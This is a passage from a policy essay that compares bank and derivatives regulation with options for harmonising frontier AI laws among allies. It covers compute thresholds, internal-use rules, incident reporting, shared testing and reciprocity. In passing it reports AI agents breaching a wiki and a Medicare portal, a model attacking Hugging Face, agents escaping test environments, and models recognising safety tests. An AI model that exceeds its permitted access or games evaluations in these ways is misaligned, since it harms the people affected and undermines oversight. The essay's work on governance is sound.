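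Later that year the CFTC proposed using the same test to decide which affiliates had to register as swap dealers, but it never adopted the proposal. Its 2020 rule used a narrower test, which excluded most subsidiaries of banking groups supervised by the Federal Reserve, so the banks kept part of what they had gained.

The affiliate rule in California's SB 53 is closer to the CFTC's successful test, because a developer can't avoid it just by rewriting a customer contract.

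### Reciprocity and the countercyclical buffer

The Basel Committee responded to leaks like the British one with reciprocity. Basel III, the standards it began to publish after the 2008 crisis, includes a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that each country can require banks to hold when lending is growing dangerously fast and stop requiring in a recession. The buffer is normally between zero and 2.5%, and a bank that falls short of it must limit dividends and other payments to shareholders.

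Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2011 that a country's higher capital requirement would have less effect if lenders elsewhere were free to replace the lost lending. Basel III removes that freedom by requiring a bank to apply each country's capital buffer to the loans it makes there, wherever the bank has its headquarters.

Suppose that a bank makes 40% of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and 60% in countries with no buffer. (The loans are equally risky.) Its own buffer is:

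(0.4 × 2%) + (0.6 × 0%) = 0.8%

If the foreign bank has €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €800 million. A bank that lends only in the host country must hold the full 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Both need the same extra capital for each euro they lend there, so the foreign bank no longer has an advantage.

This is practical because the country with the lending boom chooses the number and the bank's own supervisor enforces it. British officials don't have to inspect a bank in Frankfurt or persuade a German court that British law applies there.

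Reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5%, and a country that wants more has to ask its allies to follow. It covers banks but not the investment funds or bond buyers that could lend in their place. It also depends on the allies already measuring risk in much the same way, since a requirement of 2% of risk-weighted assets means little if two countries weight the same loan differently. Reciprocity for AI rules would need a similar agreed measure, and it would be easier to apply to an order that names a particular model than to a demand for "adequate" safety testing.

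### How long equivalence took for clearing houses

The EU and the United States tried accepting each other's rules for clearing houses, an approach called equivalence. Clearing houses had become more important because both sides now wanted swaps to go through them.

European banks used American clearing houses such as CME in Chicago. EU law would require the banks to hold much more capital for this business unless the European Commission declared the American rules equivalent and the EU's markets authority, ESMA, recognised each clearing house. In July 2013 the Commission and the CFTC announced a "path forward" on cross-border derivatives. They reached agreement on clearing houses in February 2016, 31 months later. The formal decisions followed in March, and ESMA recognised CME in June.

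The EU and the US both wanted safe clearing houses, and neither had especially lax rules. They disagreed mostly about initial margin, the money that a clearing house collects in advance in case a trader defaults. The EU wanted enough to cover two days of price changes but allowed customers' opposite positions to cancel out. The US required only enough to cover one day for customers but collected it on every customer's position separately.

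In the following example, two customers use the same broker. Margin is $1,000 per contract for one day and about $1,414 for two days, because under a common rule of thumb risk grows with the square root of time.

| Customers' positions | US method: one day, no cancelling | EU method: two days, with cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Both bet on a rise, with 100 contracts each | $200,000 | About $283,000 |
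| One bets on a rise with 100 contracts, the other on a fall with 40 | $140,000 | About $85,000 |
| One bets on a rise with 100 contracts, the other on a fall with 100 | $200,000 | $0 |

The European method is stricter in the first case and the American one in the other two. An official who compared only the number of days would have concluded that the American rule was weaker. Allies would face the same difficulty comparing AI rules, such as Illinois's yearly audit of a developer's own framework and the EU's outside evaluation of the model.

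Both sides eventually compromised. The EU accepted the American method for customers and changed its own rules to allow it. To gain EU recognition, American clearing houses had to collect two days' margin on their members' own trades in futures and similar products, except for certain farm products. The CFTC let European clearing houses registered with it follow many EU rules in place of its own.

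The long talks did not cause a crisis because the EU repeatedly postponed the higher capital charges. The postponements kept the markets open but removed much of the pressure to finish. A 31-month negotiation over AI rules would do much more harm, because new frontier models come out every few months and the rules might be out of date before the two sides accepted them.

The settlement also left out clearing houses supervised by the other American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules the EU accepted only in 2021. Either side could still change its mind. When the EU moved to give itself more power over large foreign clearing houses, the CFTC's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, complained in 2018 that it was going back on the 2016 agreement and threatened to retaliate. The EU adopted the new powers in 2019 but did not then place American clearing houses in the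 category with the heaviest supervision.

### The last part of Basel III in late 2026

The final part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee completed in December 2017, mainly limits how far large banks can use their own risk models to reduce their capital requirements. If a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and $60 billion under its own model, it must eventually use at least $72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, that raises the capital it must hold from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

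Nine years later, three of the committee's most important members are at different stages:

| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | Most of the rules have applied since 2025, with some limits phased in over several years |
| UK | Final rules published in January 2026, due to start in January 2027 |
| US | Regulators made a new proposal in March 2026 but have not adopted final rules |

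Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) says that differences in scope, strictness and timing are becoming more important for international banks.

The United States first tried to go further than its allies. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal that differed significantly from the international agreement and would have raised capital requirements. Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, and it failed. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the planned increase at 16% for the affected groups. A softer 2024 version would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest banks.

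American regulators started again on 19 March 2026, after what Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) calls "nearly three years of controversy". Federal Reserve staff expected the new package to lower banks' total capital requirements, according to OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). American regulators have thus based both a large increase in requirements and a reduction on the same international agreement.

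The new method would replace the current one for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The EU applies its version to small banks as well.

The American delay doesn't necessarily make American banks less safe. The largest ones already calculate their capital requirements twice, with a standard method and with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. They therefore have less to gain from an optimistic model than European banks had before 2025. Finding out which banks hold more capital for the same risk would require applying both sets of rules to the same loans.

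But the delay has affected other countries' timetables. In January 2025, British regulators postponed their rules by a year to see what the Americans would do. That June, the European Commission postponed the part on trading risks until 2027 to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage. The Basel Committee reviews its members' progress and publishes the results, but it can't penalise a member for being late.

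On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finish the American rules shortly, but gave no date. Under the March proposal, the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Even if regulators adopted them in December, American banks wouldn't have to follow them until about the middle of 2027.

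## What could be lost if allies adopted the same rules?

Bank regulators spent decades making their rules more alike, and some scholars think this made the 2008 financial crisis worse. If a shared rule is flawed, every country that follows it makes the same mistake. Shared frontier AI laws could have this problem too. Allies could also lose other things, including the chance to see which of several laws works best.

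### One mistake in every country

Roberta Romano, the Yale law professor who criticised the Basel rules, made the argument in a 2014 article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, restates it with figures for the capital that a bank needed before the crisis:

| $1,000 invested in | Capital needed |
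|---|---|
| A loan to a business | $80 |
| A mortgage | $40 |
| Highly rated securities backed by mortgages | $16 |
| A US government bond | $0 |

A bank with $40 of capital could hold one $1,000 mortgage or $2,500 of securities made from such mortgages. Romano thinks the low capital requirement for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when banks lent to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also giving subprime mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities made from these loans the same high grades, so banks could earn more from them without holding more capital.

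When house prices fell, banks in many countries held the same kind of security. Similar risk models led them to sell at the same time, which pushed prices down further. Romano said in a Yale lecture that if the rules hadn't encouraged banks everywhere to follow the same strategies, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the ..." (reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, 2015). She points out that banks held more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which didn't have to follow the Basel rules.

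Romano proposes letting a country depart from the Basel rules if the other members approve its alternative. They would then monitor the effects and withdraw their approval if the alternative increased the risk to the global financial system. A country might, for example, replace the risk weights with a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's borrowing regardless of what the bank invests in.

There is good evidence that capital rules changed what banks did. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examines separate vehicles that banks set up to hold $1.3 trillion of assets. The banks guaranteed the vehicles and so kept the risk, but designed the guarantees to reduce the capital they had to hold. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for these assets as for any others, and their banks set up hardly any such vehicles.

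But common rules can't be the whole explanation. American banks faced much the same requirements, yet *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2014) found that the typical bank held a trivial amount of these securities while some large banks held more than their core capital. The $16 figure was also partly the result of American rules. The US hadn't yet adopted the Basel standard that linked capital to credit ratings, but its regulators had written a similar rule themselves, as Romano concedes in a footnote. Banks also copy one another without any rule, partly because a government is more likely to rescue them if they all fail together.

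Weak national rules and supervision may have done as much damage. The World Bank's *Bank Regulation and Supervision* uses a survey of 143 jurisdictions to compare countries that had a banking crisis in 2007–09 with those that avoided one. The crisis countries defined capital more loosely, restricted banks' activities outside banking less and were more lenient about bad loans. Their regulators also had less power to make a troubled bank fix its problems. The researchers say these comparisons don't prove what caused the crisis. Barth, Caprio and Levine are less cautious in *Guardians of Finance*, arguing that senior regulators had the evidence and authority to act but chose not to.

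The World Bank's findings support Romano's argument in one respect, because they suggest that countries with stricter rules than their neighbours fared better. But Basel sets only a minimum, so those countries were free to exceed it.

In frontier AI, the closest thing to a Basel risk weight would be a common safety test. If allies all treated a model as safe to release once it passed one set of tests, developers everywhere would prepare for those tests, and any danger the tests missed would reach every ally. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did.

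Suppose each test misses 10% of dangerous models. If all allies use the same test, 10% get through. If three allies use tests with unrelated weaknesses and share their results, only 0.1% of dangerous models get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The real benefit would be smaller, because testers borrow one another's methods and a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe models will fail at least one of the three.

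Romano's argument is a good reason not to adopt a single test or a single list of approved safeguards. It is a weak objection to a common reporting deadline, because a duty to report a break-in within three days doesn't push developers towards the same design. Romano similarly accepts that a leverage ratio wouldn't steer banks into the same assets, and that regulators can cooperate on supervision without matching their rules.

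Governments can also make the same mistake without agreeing to common rules, as the EU and the American states did when they left inference out of their compute thresholds.

### What could allies learn from different laws?

CSIS describes the American states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can draw on when it writes a federal law. So far the states have mostly tested which rules can become law. California's governor vetoed the bill with the shutdown requirement, so nobody knows whether that requirement would have made models safer. The experiments have also become more alike. After California passed SB 53, lawmakers in New York and Massachusetts quickly brought their own bills closer to it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

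Illinois's yearly audit could teach other governments more, but officials would have to start measuring before the audits begin in 2028. They would need to know:

- how often developers broke their own safety frameworks before anyone audited them
- how many breaches the auditors found, how serious those were and how quickly the developers fixed them
- how many breaches the auditors missed and somebody else discovered later
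- how much the audits cost and whether they delayed any releases.

The third figure matters because an auditor who finds nothing may have visited a careful company or done a careless job.

Even with these figures, officials couldn't measure the effect of audits just by comparing Illinois with California, because the same few companies operate in both. If an audit leads OpenAI to improve its security, Californians benefit too, so the comparison would miss the improvement. Officials could compare each developer before and after its first audit, though a lot else will change in the meantime.

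Congress might also end the Illinois trial before it starts. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would still require independent assessments nationwide, but Congress would have adopted them without any results from Illinois.

Regulators can sometimes test a rule change with a randomized experiment. Romano's example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2004 lifted a restriction on short sales (bets that a share's price will fall) for a random selection of shares. The harm that company managers had predicted didn't appear, and the commission changed the rule. The commission had many shares to compare, with new prices throughout the day. Regulators of frontier AI would have far less data, because there are only a handful of developers and the event that the laws are meant to prevent is very rare.

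Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year under one law and 0.5% under another. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is about 82% under the first law and 90% under the second, so there will probably be no catastrophe under either. Officials would have to wait about 300 years to be 95% sure of seeing a catastrophe under the worse law. They also couldn't justify waiting for one, especially as the victims might live in a country that had rejected the law being tested.

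Near misses are more informative than catastrophes. If AI agents broke out of their test environments 40 times a year and a new rule cut that to 20, officials would probably notice within a year or two. Counting near misses helps only if they have the same causes as catastrophes and allies count the same things. California could look safer than the EU just because its law counts fewer kinds of incident. Bengio and colleagues say a lack of incident reporting is why so little is known about whether current safety practices work. Allies that want to learn from different safety rules need common definitions of what to report.

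### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A rule that needs every government's consent can require only what the least willing one will accept. Chatham House sees this danger in the United Nations, which makes agreements by consensus. CSIS sees something similar in the four duties that all nine of its frameworks share, and calls them the "minimum common denominator".

Those duties may not achieve much by themselves. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. In a rating by SaferAI, another safety group, the best company scored 34% for its risk management. Many of these companies had already published safety frameworks, though both groups want stricter safety measures and may grade harshly.

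Lawmakers removed some stronger duties from earlier drafts. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk. CSIS regrets this change because it believes no authority could have made Anthropic hold back Mythos in April 2026. Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but only by using export controls.

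How much a weak common standard costs depends on whether it is a minimum or a maximum. Suppose allies agree only that large developers must publish and follow a safety framework:

| | Rules now | With a common minimum | With a common maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Framework and yearly audit, both from 2028 | No change | Loses the audit |
| EU | Framework and outside evaluation, under the Code | No change | Loses the evaluation |
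| California | Framework | No change | No change |
| Canada | Nothing binding | Gains the framework | Gains the framework |

Canada would gain whether the shared rules set a minimum or a maximum, but only a maximum would take protection away from anyone. Companies would prefer a maximum because they would have one rule to follow. The EU set a similar maximum for its members, which generally can't add restrictions on AI systems unless the AI Act allows them.

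A minimum standard can also become a maximum in practice. Once developers comply with an international standard, they can argue that any government seeking stricter rules is out of step with its allies. New York's lawmakers weakened their bill to resemble California's, although nothing in California's law required them to.

The objection is strongest against maximum harmonisation and against giving every government a veto. It isn't a reason for Canada or Britain to remain without binding rules.

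### Sovereignty, delay and capture

Any common rule takes some choices away from governments. Bengio and colleagues note that countries have different cultures and institutions, and may accept different levels of risk. Allies disagree about how far the law should go to prevent manipulation, but none of them wants a model to help terrorists build a biological weapon. A common list of social harms would therefore take more sovereignty from them than common rules on weapons would. A country with no frontier developer also has less freedom to protect than its government may think, as Britain discovered when it asked for an exemption from the American export order.

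Negotiations are also slow. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve every month, while major laws usually take years. Changing an agreement can be as hard as reaching one. Romano suspects that regulators were reluctant to revisit the capital requirement for mortgages partly because so many countries would have had to agree.

A treaty with a fixed compute threshold could become outdated in the same way. CSIS points out that the threshold might prove too low if the models above it cause no trouble, or too high if smaller models acquire the same abilities. A common format for incident reports would last longer because it doesn't depend on how developers train their models. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) uses the example of shipping containers. Countries agreed on a standard container, even though the trucks that carry it drive on the left in some countries and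 on the right in others.

Another danger is capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. CSIS reports that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on all the frameworks it compared. While laws remain separate, these companies have to win in every legislature. New York and California dropped outside evaluations from their bills amid industry opposition, but Illinois kept its audit. If the three states had negotiated a single text, all three might have ended up without an audit.

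Of the nine frameworks, the two with the most industry involvement were also the lightest: the Seoul commitments, which leading AI companies signed in 2024, and Anthropic's own proposal, the only one without security measures such as protecting a model's weights. CSIS thinks companies may want flexibility rather than less safety. That is plausible, but a flexible duty is also harder to enforce. Governments still can't leave developers out of the drafting, because only developers know what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal tests.

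*Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that keeping laws different favours the largest companies, because they can afford to build different systems for different countries. If five laws each cost $4 million to comply with, the total is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The revenue threshold in the American states' laws reduces this problem, but the EU's systemic-risk duties have no such threshold.

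If allies' laws had to match, one lobbying victory could weaken them all, which is a good reason to let countries exceed a common rule. But the risk of regulatory capture is a poor reason to have no common rule, because the same companies already lobby each government separately, and a small country may have few experts of its own to check what they say.

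## What is the least that allies would need to harmonise?

Allies learned from their shared rules on oil, chips and banks that such rules fail without capable inspectors, and that companies exploit small differences in definitions. How much else they can apply to frontier AI depends on four ways in which it differs from those industries.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, most of them American, and officials know every leading developer by name. Evasion through front companies is therefore a smaller worry than it was with sanctions on Russia, which could move oil on tankers with obscure owners. A bigger worry is that allies now rely on officials in Washington and California, much as European authorities relied on AIG's American supervisor.

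Models are also easier than lithography machines to copy and to use from abroad. Even a week-long gap between allies' rules could therefore do permanent harm, which makes the eleven-month delay between American and Dutch export controls seem an even more worrying precedent. The comparison is too pessimistic for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw it. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026, whereas ASML can't take back a machine it has sold.

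AI regulators have no agreed measure of danger, which weakens the comparison with finance. Bank supervisors can require capital worth 8% of risk-weighted assets, and customs officers can look up a six-digit code, but AI regulators have nothing better than training compute. Equivalence and reciprocity would therefore be harder for them. A common rule would work best if it relied on events that officials can recognise, such as the theft of a model.

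Finally, an AI model can do harm before its release. Sanctions and bank rules mostly concern transactions, but the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released or sold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites closer precedents in nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors at plants, and in drug development, where companies must give officials detailed trial plans before they start testing.

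### The weakest link

If several families each build one stretch of a city wall and attackers can choose where to climb, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). The wall example comes from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

Suppose that four jurisdictions each leave a 0.1% chance per year of an AI disaster that would affect all the allies, and a fifth leaves a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

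1 − (0.999^4 × 0.98) ≈ 2.39%

| Change | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 2.39% |
| The four careful jurisdictions eliminate their risk | 2.00% |
| The fifth halves its risk to 1% | 1.40% |
| The fifth matches the others at 0.1% | 0.50% |

Perfect laws in four places would achieve less than a mediocre improvement in the fifth. (The other four still matter a little here, so this is a milder version of Hirshleifer's rule.)

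Hirshleifer also found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when their efforts add up. Varian explains that nobody gains by building a wall higher than the lowest neighbour's, and nobody can rely on a neighbour's higher wall, so everyone tends to match. But they could match at any height from zero up to the one that suits the least motivated builder. A legal standard of care gives them a height to aim for, which is a good argument for minimum harmonisation.

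Testing is different because if one institute discovers that a model can help design a pathogen and warns the other allies, they don't have to discover it themselves. Hirshleifer calls this the best-shot rule, and finds that it makes neglect worse because most people wait for somebody else to do the work. Allies therefore need a common minimum for containing models and reporting incidents, but for testing they mainly need the best institute's findings.

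The weakest-link calculation can overstate the risk from a jurisdiction with weak laws. If every developer in the fifth jurisdiction also sells in the strictest one and uses the same safeguards everywhere, that jurisdiction's risk may already be close to 0.1%. This doesn't apply to models that developers never sell. A country with weak laws and no frontier developer may also add very little risk until a developer moves there.

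If countries outside the alliance add a 3% chance of a disaster, the total chance starts at about 5.3%, and bringing the fifth ally up to standard reduces it only to 3.5%. That is still worth doing, but most of the risk would remain.

### A common list of models

CSIS counts about 15 models with enough training compute to trigger the EU's strictest duties but not California's. Allies could close this gap by choosing one threshold, but the right number changes over time. Lawmakers meant the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover a few exceptional models, yet Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

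Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. The EU has some of the mechanisms this would require. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and its scientific panel advises on how to classify models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Allies could keep different thresholds if they shared a list of models. Any ally could add a model that met its own legal test, and the others would then apply whatever frontier rules they had. There is a precedent in the allies' shared list of goods used in Russian weapons, which four governments used to target the same goods without adopting the same licensing laws. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would join the list when its developer notified the European Commission. But if the developer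 avoided the EU, the model would stay off the list unless another ally could designate models below 10^26 operations.

Americans would object that a decision in Brussels could create duties for a company in Texas that sells nothing in Europe. A definition based on abilities would also be hard to apply, because officials would have to test a model before they knew whether they had the right to test it. They could avoid this by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, and removing a model from the list if tests showed it to be harmless.

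### Models that stay inside the company

California and New York already regulate internal use, so allies have wording to copy. Kwon and Casper found several weaknesses in that wording. Under both laws, a large developer is expected to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Officials receive summaries rather than the test results behind them. A developer could also assess a model in January, train it a little more every day in February and have a much more capable one by March, without making any single change that counted as important under its own criteria.

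In the EU, a developer must submit the detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, officials would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept the exclusion for research, testing and development, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text (2026) shows. The Commission still asked about testing in its first requests for information, including whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of, as Constantin reports.

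Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed American law. It would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and outsiders have no sign that an internal model exists. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, although they don't have to list their internal models.

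A sensible minimum would be for allies to require developers to assess the risks and send their home government a short notice before giving a frontier model real work inside the company. Ten developers with five such models each would send only 50 notices. The main objection is that researchers change experimental models constantly, and paperwork for every version would slow down all research, including safety research. Governments could reduce this burden by limiting the requirement to models with significant permissions, such as access to the internet or the ability to change the company's code or start training runs.

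Some allies don't urgently need this rule. If nobody trains frontier models in Australia, Australians gain much more from a good internal-use law in California than from one of their own. But an Australian law would impose almost no burden while there were no developers to regulate, and it would remove one reason for a developer to move there.

### Incident reports that reach every ally

Australia's government didn't know for months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Few governments have rules that would prevent a similar delay. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looks for rules that specify who receives a report, what harm triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Across the twenty jurisdictions, it records 27 provisions on serious incidents, some of which are only recommendations, and 78 cases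 where a rule is absent. Britain has 44 provisions on general-purpose AI and Australia has 45, but only two in each country concern serious incidents.

Allies also need to agree on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires the harm to have happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that waiting for harm is too late for some dangers. A developer may see somebody steal its weights but can't see what the thief does with them. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose similar treatment for three events: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or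 nuclear weapon; someone takes a model's weights; or a developer loses control of a model.

The researchers applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three qualified for neither. The last group included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though the system is designed to catch AI help with weapons. The researchers wrote the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, so the exercise is better for finding blind spots than for measuring accuracy.

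Another of their ideas comes from the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which require a firm to add up incidents with the same cause. OpenAI's agents took over a wiki, visited RubyGems and breached the Medicare portal within a few months. Each incident might look minor to the government that hears about it. If the three had a common cause, an authority that knew of them all would have had a much better warning.

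New York's reporting deadlines, 72 hours or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, would make a reasonable common standard. The authority that received a report would have to notify every ally immediately. Under such a rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach roughly three days after OpenAI discovered it.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) includes quick incident reports among the aims of Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on AI, but gives no definition or deadline. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a common risk classification modelled on the international scale for nuclear accidents. A common classification could help governments explain an incident to the public, but they shouldn't wait to agree on a score before warning one another.

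The best argument against notifying all allies of an incident is that reports can leak. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by how safely the British and American institutes could share it with an international network. Definitions of incidents are safe to share by default. Detailed reports on cyber incidents at frontier developers are among the most sensitive items, because thieves could learn from them how to steal a model. Thurnherr thinks less detailed reports might be acceptable. The notice to all allies could therefore name the model, the kind of event and the countries affected, while the technical details go only to the authorities that need them.

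### Test results and access

Britain's AISI tested Mythos while the EU was still asking for access. Sharing among allies would reduce such gaps, and they have some experience of joint testing to build on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States didn't take part in the third, and there is no published record of a fourth. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the network "has frayed".

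Thurnherr would share evaluation standards and software by default. An institute should normally withhold results it obtained before a model's release until the model is out, then decide case by case whether to share them with the network. Before release, these results and early access to the model are in the most sensitive category, although an institute might share early access with one trusted ally.

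These limits mostly protect the institutes' relationship with developers, who could stop cooperating. Thurnherr expects this reason for the limits to weaken if institutes gain the power to compel cooperation, which AISI still lacks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain could keep AISI as a separate source of expertise and create an independent regulator, which might preserve some of the developers' goodwill.

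Allies could meet the minimum without sharing full results or access. An institute that finds a severe danger could send the other allies a short warning, describing the dangerous ability and stating whether the developer has fixed the problem. The allies' own experts could then decide whether to ask for more.

Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes stop repeating one another's work, much as Romano warned about banks. As a compromise, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that countries with few testers could reuse evidence that another team's test environment is secure, and spend their time checking whatever is different in their own. Nobody yet has a reliable method for deciding which findings still apply in a new setting.

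### When one ally restricts a model

If the EU ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, the company could keep selling it in Canada. Canada could prevent this by applying the EU's restriction to the companies under its own authority, an approach modelled on the bank rules for countercyclical buffers.

Automatic reciprocity would have worked badly in June 2026, because Britain would have had to help enforce the American order against Anthropic while asking for an exemption from it. It's also hard to imagine the United States letting European officials take an American model off the American market.

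Reciprocity is also less necessary than it looks, because most frontier developers are American and an American order can reach their models almost everywhere without allies' help. It matters more when a smaller ally discovers the danger, or when cloud companies in several countries host copies of the same model. Even then, allies could start with a weaker commitment, under which the government that restricts a model would explain why and the others would decide within 48 hours whether to follow.

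*Advancing a Global Framework* proposes cooperation modelled on the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, with standard procedures for sharing information, running joint investigations and collecting evidence. These procedures would help officials prove what a company did, but they wouldn't oblige any country to withdraw an AI model.

### Enough people to act

Even identical rules need capable officials to enforce them, as allies learned from the Toshiba Machine case. Specialists are scarce: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI for specialist non-profits and government institutes. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI in the United States has far less.

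A fixed quota for each ally would therefore be a mistake. If the EU, the UK, the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia each had to employ 50 evaluators, they would need 350 in total, which might be nearly everyone in the field. Smaller allies would hire evaluators away from the institutes that all the allies depend on.

A more realistic minimum is that each ally can receive a report at any hour, understand it within a day or two and issue a lawful order. An ally could borrow testers from another country. The Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will open AISI's expertise to other countries. Allies could check one another with drills, such as sending a fictional report of stolen model weights on a Saturday night and recording how long each authority took to reach someone able to act on it. A drill would show whether such a person was available, but it can't prove that the authority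 would stand up to a powerful company.

### Which element closes which gap?

Asterisks mark inferences from the evidence rather than published proposals.

| Gap | Element that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model falls between two compute thresholds | Common list of models* | Models that no ally has the power to list |
| No law covers an unreleased model | Assessment and notice before significant internal use* | Developers outside the alliance |
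| The victim's government never hears of an incident | Early triggers from Gomez and colleagues, with notice to all allies within 72 hours* | Incidents that the developer misses |
| Only one institute knows of a danger | Short warning to the other allies* | Models that no institute has tested |
| A model banned by one ally stays on sale in another | Reasons from the first ally and a decision by the others within 48 hours* | Allies that decide not to follow |
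| An authority has legal powers but too few experts | Drills* and borrowed British testers | The worldwide shortage of specialists |
| People everywhere have copied a model's weights | None of the six after publication* | Nearly all of the risk |

If allies could agree on only one element, incident notice would be the best choice. They could adopt it without agreeing on how to measure danger, and it would take little work in a year without incidents. Allies would also learn from the notices which models to restrict and where their other rules were failing. Coverage of internal models should come next, at least in the countries where developers work, because a reporting rule does little good if it exempts the models most likely to surprise their developers.

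### Common standards or common law?

Some researchers would rather make different laws work together than write a common one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which Google's charitable arm funded, calls this regulatory interoperability and defines it as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules". It studies nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web, and concludes that governments should agree early on definitions and measurements and develop ways to verify compliance. Its plan for governments is slow. Verification systems come in the third and fourth years and cross-border integration finishes only in the fifth, by which time several generations of frontier models would have been released and replaced.

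Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every AI system carry a machine-readable file, a little like a nutrition label. Laws would still define what is acceptable, and a technical standard would define how companies show that they comply. The proposal is based on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that spread without a treaty because the US government required it from suppliers.

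That is a promising way to spread a format, but the proposed file covers bias, energy use and the origins of training data. A regulator couldn't use it to learn whether a model could build a weapon or escape from a test. Allies could add fields for these capabilities, though Wasi and colleagues concede that an AI model may behave differently after certification when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

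At the other extreme, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would set safety standards and inspect frontier developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Governments might eventually require approval before large training runs. An agency could do more about unreleased models than a standard could, because inspectors can look for things that a company hasn't reported. But governments would have to give up more sovereignty and trust the agency with some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

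*From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a middle course in which Britain would align its own frontier rules with the EU's and with the voluntary commitments that countries and companies have already made. Britain would then have binding duties without waiting for a treaty.

Shared standards are enough for matters of format, such as the layout of an incident report, but they can't give a government legal powers it lacks. If Canada adopted an excellent technical standard but passed no statute, its officials still couldn't order a developer to hand over test results.

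### What can stay different

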